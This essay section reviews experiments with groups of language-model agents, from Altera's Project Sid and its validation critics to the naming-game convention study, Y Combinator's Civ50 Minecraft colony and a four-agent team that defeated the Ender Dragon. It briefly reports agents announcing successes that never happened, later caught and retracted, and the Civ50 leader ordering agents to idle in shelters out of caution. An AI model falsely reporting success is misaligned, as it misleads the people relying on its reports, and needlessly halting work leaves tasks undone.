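Since the 1970s, social scientists have used agent-based models, simulations in which many agents follow simple rules, to study how individual choices add up to patterns such as segregation. Critics have long objected that a modeller can adjust such a simulation to produce almost any result. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) asked whether language models had helped. They reviewed 35 studies, including Project Sid, and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective judgments of whether the behaviour looked right.

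Larooij and Törnberg first accused Altera of "merely observing the simulated system and claiming that it matches human behavior". The journal version of their paper, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), was milder. It criticised Altera for arguing from a general similarity to human behaviour "without offering rigorous benchmarks".

"Merely observing" is an unfair description of the experiments on jobs and taxes, in which Altera removed modules, froze the constitution and repeated each version several times. These controls show what the parts of Altera's system do, but not that people would behave the same way. Larooij and Törnberg similarly argue that tests of a model's internal consistency mostly verify that it works as intended.

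The review also wrongly describes Altera as checking whether agents took on roles that matched their predefined traits. The agents in the jobs experiment all had the same traits. One person classified all the studies, which Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge as a limitation. The mistake does not affect their main complaint, because Altera did not compare any of its social results with data from people.

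The journal version sets out three minimum requirements. Researchers should test the mechanism or outcome the simulation is meant to explain, compare it with human data or preregistered experimental benchmarks, and report results from several runs, with checks on important settings where feasible.

Project Sid does worst on the comparison with people. Altera could have asked 30 human players to build a village for 20 minutes and compared the jobs they chose with the agents' jobs. The project fails the first requirement in the religion experiment, where Altera wanted to study conversion but measured vocabulary. Altera repeated the experiments on jobs and taxes but not the one on religion and memes, and it reported no tests of different prompt wordings in any of the social experiments.

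Cost is one likely reason the large simulation was run only once, though that doesn't make its result more reliable. In the jobs experiment, each agent generated a new goal every 5 to 10 seconds. At that rate, 500 agents playing for two and a half hours would need between 450,000 and 900,000 calls to a language model for goals alone.

Whether Altera needed human data depends on what it was trying to show. The company presented its experiments partly as benchmarks for agents, and an engineer can test without human data whether a social module changes behaviour. But Altera also wrote that its results opened new avenues for "large-scale societal simulations", which do require such data.

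Ye and colleagues ask for the strongest checks when a simulation is used to guide policy, and fewer when it is used to explain why something happens. Even a simulation that only explores a possibility should show that its result does not depend on a single prompt, model or random starting point. The jobs and tax experiments partly meet this minimum standard because Altera repeated them, but the religion experiment does not meet it.

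Larooij and Törnberg also warn of "data leakage", in which a model reproduces patterns from its training data and researchers mistake them for new behaviour. The laws passed under Trump and Harris are an obvious possible example. Still, they see some promise in simulations with language models, because older agent-based models could not easily represent stories and shared beliefs. The son's plan in the torch story, for instance, depended on a rumour and a religion, which would be hard to write as simple rules.

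### From Minecraft to spreadsheets

Yang later gave a less flattering account of the simulations in an interview for Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*. He said groups of agents fell into endless loops of polite agreement or kept pursuing goals they could not reach, and the company had to add countermeasures to "make sure it wouldn't collapse".

He did not specify whether the company intervened during runs or redesigned the agents between them. Interventions during a run would contradict the launch claim that the agents could operate for hours or days without human help. Changes between runs would be ordinary engineering, but would also mean that the company had kept adjusting the agents until their society held together. Altera had hinted at such changes in its launch post, crediting a condensed memory of recent events with reducing endless action loops. The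 post also described a test in which a queen gave tasks to managers, who passed them on to workers, and one agent's failure to communicate could lead the whole group away from its goal.

Science Focus nevertheless repeated the claims about emerald currency and bribery, long after Altera had published a report that contained no evidence for either.

The independence that had made headlines was a problem for people who played with the agents. A Reddit user quoted by CryptoSlate at the launch found that the agents could build weapons and hand over tools on request but often did whatever they wanted. Yang told Mitchell that about half a million players had tried the agents and that many did not know how to treat them, because they were more than ordinary game characters but not as good as human companions. He told Science Focus more bluntly that an agent would say, "I want to do my own thing,"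 and run away, which was "not a good product that people want".

Science Focus compared this to the paperclip maximiser, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that consumes everything on Earth to make paperclips. The comparison is strained because Altera had designed its agents to keep their own goals while paying attention to others, and ignoring a player's request was a predictable side effect.

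By August 2025, Altera had renamed itself Fundamental Research Labs and raised more money in a round led by the venture arm of Prosus, a technology group. Prosus's announcement (2025) gave the size of the round as $33 million in the headline and $30 million in the text, and the company's total funding as over $40 million. It still called Project Sid "the world's first agent civilization" and said the 1,000 agents had worked together to complete tasks more effectively than they could individually. Altera's report contains no experiment that makes this comparison, and the company had written in 2024 that agents advanced fastest through Minecraft's tools when they communicated less.

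The company had moved from games to office software at the end of 2024. Its agent completed 48.45% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of how well AI can operate ordinary computer programs. Prosus described this as nearly double the score of other leading laboratories at the time. In 2025, the company launched Fairies, a general assistant for desktop computers, and Shortcut, an agent that builds and edits Excel spreadsheets. In blind comparisons, managers at firms such as McKinsey and Goldman Sachs preferred Shortcut's work to that of first-year analysts at those firms in 89% of cases.

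Yang still hoped to build digital humans, but he told Science Focus that people did not necessarily want a conscious machine and that making agents similar to humans "could be counterproductive". He now expected office workers to direct teams of specialised agents, each of which would be as capable as an expert and, unlike the villagers, would follow instructions.

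## What later groups of AI agents did, 2025 to 2026

While Altera moved into office software, other researchers kept testing groups of language models, some with much shorter prompts. Their experiments help show whether agents form roles, rules and shared ideas when nobody has told them to act as priests or tax campaigners.

### The naming game

The most tightly controlled of these studies did without a game world. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, had groups of 24 agents play the naming game, a simple model of how a group comes to share a word or custom. It works like this:

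1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives a list of ten letters, shuffled afresh, and a record of its last five plays, including what its partners chose and how many points it won or lost.
3. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both agents' records and picks another pair.

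The prompt described a two-player game in which each agent should maximise its own points. It didn't mention a wider group, so no agent had a reason to seek agreement among all 24. Groups using Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round, while groups using the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed.

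A test of Llama 3.1 with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this happened. An agent that matched its partner on the first play chose the same letter again 99.4% of the time, while one that didn't match switched letters 97.3% of the time. A letter that gets slightly ahead therefore produces more matches, and each match makes both agents more likely to choose that letter again.

This is a clearer case of emergent behaviour than anything Altera measured, because the prompt rewarded agreement between two players and the whole group came to agree. It is still a much smaller achievement than a tax system or a religion.

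Llama 3.1 agents chose Q and M about equally often on their first play, yet all 40 groups ended up with M. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents chose after failing to match with both letters. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next in 85% of cases, while an agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q in only 45%. Over many plays, this difference led the groups to M. Testing a single agent's first choice would not have revealed it.

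Altera's towns also consisted of copies of one model, so some of their shared topics may have had a similar origin. Ashery and colleagues did more than Altera to check for such effects. They reworded the prompt in two ways and replaced the letters with random six-character strings, and the groups still agreed, again with a bias toward particular names. The random strings make it less likely that the models were only repeating conventions from their training data, since people have no convention of using names like "XtmT2C". But the bias still came from the model, and different models favoured different names.

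### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter, and introduced "committed" agents that always chose the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that changed the whole group's choice.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
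|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any pressure. At the other extreme, 16 of the 24 agents are a majority. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%, but these results give no single figure for language models. The Llama 3 agents also had a shorter memory than the others, at three plays, and were tested in only three runs instead of ten.

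Altera's three influencers made up about 11% of the agents who could comment on the tax law, and its 20 priests made up 4% of their world. Both shares fall within the range in the table, but the experiments differed in how agents were influenced. The committed agents never argued for their letter, and other agents adopted it because they lost points when they failed to match. Altera's citizens lost nothing by ignoring an influencer, and the tax law changed through a vote.

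The priests also had the advantage of all starting in one town, so their neighbours would have heard about the religion far more often than under the naming game's random pairing. Ashery and colleagues name realistic social networks as a next step for their work.

The two studies also defined success differently. An agent in the naming game had to give up its old letter to use the new one, and a convention counted as overturned only when 95% of recent plays were matches. Altera counted a single mention of spaghetti as success. It could have run a closer equivalent by giving the agents two rival churches and recording which one each agent currently supported.

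### Fifty agents and a ration ledger

Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes an experiment much more like Project Sid. In October 2026, Y Combinator, a startup investor, and Olam Labs, which builds test environments for groups of agents, placed 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol in a Minecraft world for three hours. The agents' only goal was "Build a thriving civilization." In this run, called Civ50, the agents had a directory of one another, private messages and a shared computer where they could save files.

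In the first 90 seconds, the 50 agents cut down almost every tree within reach. Then night fell and the monsters came out. Of the run's 34 deaths, 22 came in the first 20 minutes, and the agents dropped many of their ambitious projects. Food was scarce with so many to feed, and they spent much of the remaining time in crowded shelters.

The agents responded by setting up a kind of government, with written rules, permits and appointed operators. An agent called Ines kept the ration ledger and handled requests for food. In one message, Ines approved a single cooked cod for an agent named Lorcan and told him which chest to take it from. The colony's leader, Ada, wrote a memo requiring proof that an agent had eaten before the ledger could record the food as served. The agents sent about 5,900 messages in all, or roughly 39 per agent per hour.

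The press treated this as a comic failure. Tyson (2026), in *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, blamed "paralyzing bureaucracy" in the headline. According to 快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese news report, four agents spent 11 minutes choosing a dedicated operator to fertilise one wheat field.

That was wasteful, but the ledger itself was a reasonable answer to a shortage. The agents' caution is harder to defend, because an agent that died lost only the items it was carrying. Yet after the third night Ada ordered the others to "Idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks." The software may have encouraged this caution by adding a line to a log on an agent's computer each time it died. The agent then had a lasting record of its deaths but no comparable record of what it had gained by taking risks.

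Civ50 is better evidence of rule-making than Altera's tax vote because the Civ50 agents wrote their own rules in response to a problem that arose during the run. Unlike Altera's agents, they had a reason to create institutions, apparently hunger.

The institutions were hardly new, though, since ledgers, permits and approvals are common in the text that language models learn from. 林 (2026) says in the Taiwanese report *研究揭AI代理群Minecraft困境* that the researchers noticed similar patterns in agents that write software. The colony may have resembled an office because the model had learned office procedures.

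### Why Ada led

Ada became the leader because she was first in the agent directory. Other agents messaged her for approval, and she wrote the settlement plan that everyone could read. No prompt assigned her the role, so an observer who saw only the messages might conclude that the group had recognised a capable organiser.

A simpler explanation is the order of the names in the directory. Fifty copies of one model, each looking for someone to coordinate with, are likely to pick the same name from the same list. This is a sensible way to choose a leader quickly, and the hierarchy did arise through the agents' interaction. But the choice of Ada isn't evidence of her skill or reputation, and the experimenters had in effect nominated her by how they ordered the list.

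Ashery and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the list of letters for every agent on every play. A directory could be shuffled in the same way. If each agent received the names in a different order and the group still settled on one leader, the order could not explain the choice. Ines's job is harder to explain by list order, since she wasn't at the top, but Ada may have appointed her.

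Altera's results need the same scrutiny, because experimenters can influence a group through lists, starting positions and the timing of messages as well as through prompts. Such influence is easier to investigate in Civ50, because Y Combinator, unlike Altera, released its software and files from the run.

The agents' behavior also depends on the underlying model. In two companion games, the researchers set teams of GPT-6.1 Sol agents against teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents. 快科技 reports that the GPT teams split work into small tasks and exchanged messages constantly, while the Claude teams followed one leader and reached decisions more democratically. When a fault stopped agents from breaking blocks in Bed Wars, a Minecraft team game, GPT agents found a workaround and shared it, while some Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable.

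The GPT team won six of seven matches in the other game, Mindustry, which combines factories and combat. Two equally good teams would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in eight, so the score is weaker evidence than the difference in style. Agents running the same GPT model worked like a swarm in these games but had gathered around a single leader in Civ50, which suggests the setting matters too.

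### Four agents and a dragon

Google DeepMind gave a much smaller group of agents a more definite goal, which was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that started with nothing in a random world. To reach the dragon, players must collect rare materials in the Nether, a dangerous second dimension, then find an underground stronghold and activate a portal there to a third dimension, the End. The agents played by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, the library that Altera had used, and reading the text output.

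The agents received a single paragraph of instructions about the game. It assigned no roles and stated that "the players decide how to share the work," so it invited a division of labour without specifying one. The agents also had general instructions, the same as for any other task, to check their results, build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory.

Ten minutes into the run, an agent called janesick proposed roles in the chat. Within a minute, another agent, auratian, answered with a different plan, and a third replied "Copy that!" Soon one agent was scouting for food, one was mining diamonds, one was making iron tools and one was preparing the portal to the Nether. These roles changed with the task, and the agent that had begun by gathering food later destroyed six of the ten crystals that healed the dragon.

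Altera inferred its agents' jobs from their stated intentions. The dragon run offers firmer evidence, because the game's log and the agents' programs record what each one did. These records also show an idea spreading. Nineteen minutes in, gyldenia warned the others about a fault in Mineflayer's crafting function and explained how to avoid it. A piece of code with the fix later appeared in 655 programs, including some by each of the four agents. This shows that the agents put the idea into practice, which a keyword search can't show for a religion.

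The agents sometimes announced things that had not happened. Altera had designed its Cognitive Controller to reduce this problem. One of auratian's programs reported a success that never occurred, and auratian retracted it two minutes later. Another agent, janesick, burned to death while carrying materials and one second later claimed to be bringing them back, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction. In both cases, the agents caught the error afterwards by comparing what they had said with what had happened in the game.

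The team ran 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. The final fight took almost 14 of those hours. The dragon kept returning to full health as the agents attacked it. About 21 hours in, auratian identified the crystals as the cause and worked out how to reach them by climbing pillars of dirt. The agents also died on purpose when it was useful. At one point all four jumped into the void within six minutes, which sent them home and reset a dragon that had got stuck.

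The team exchanged only 229 messages before the win, about two per agent per hour, or one-twentieth of the rate in Civ50. A group can therefore divide up a long task with very little conversation. Civ50's agents didn't necessarily talk too much, though, because four agents have less to coordinate than fifty, and these four could also read one another's notes.

### Goals the game can check

The server recorded an achievement when the dragon died, so nobody had to judge whether the team had succeeded. No server log entry can show that a civilization is thriving, so people have to judge that for themselves. Tyson called Civ50 a failure in the headline, but someone who valued public administration might call the ration system a success. Altera had faced the same difficulty in judging whether its agents had built a civilization that worked.

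A definite goal also gives agents a way to measure their progress. The Gemini team could see from the dragon's health that its tactics weren't working. In Civ50, the clearest signals were hunger and death, and the agents increasingly organised themselves to avoid both. That may explain why the Civ50 agents hid from danger while the Gemini team died hundreds of times and carried on, although the groups also differed in model, size and instructions.

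But a goal the game can check reveals less about social life. Faldor and colleagues mention a single Claude Opus 5 agent that had already defeated the dragon using 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, so winning doesn't require a society or even a team. They ran their own experiment only once, and it's unclear how often four agents would succeed. The run cost about $520 up to the win at the list price they give, so others could afford to repeat it.

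### Which of Altera's limits remain

In the dragon run, the agents largely overcame the poor navigation and building that Altera had reported. They bridged a lake of lava, built a portal together and located the stronghold by throwing two objects that fly toward it and calculating where their paths crossed. Their estimate, 1.3 kilometres from their village, was 43 metres from the portal room. They kept working toward one goal for more than a day, while Altera's longest reported tests lasted just over four hours.

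The agents did this without vision. Mineflayer gave them text descriptions that included even blocks hidden behind solid rock, and a plugin planned routes around obstacles. The run therefore shows that agents can make up for the lack of sight by calculating, but not how well they would play from the screen. The game was also set to Easy, which makes monsters less dangerous and prevents players from starving to death.

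Later experiments left most of Altera's other limitations unaddressed. Civ50 showed agents reacting to hunger, but a prompt still told them to build a civilization, so neither Minecraft run tested whether agents would pursue survival, curiosity or community without an assigned goal. Neither run came close to the thousand agents that had overloaded Altera's server. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, like GPT-4o, were trained on human writing before the game. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that their model already had extensive knowledge of Minecraft, and GPT-6.1 Sol must have had similar knowledge of rationing.
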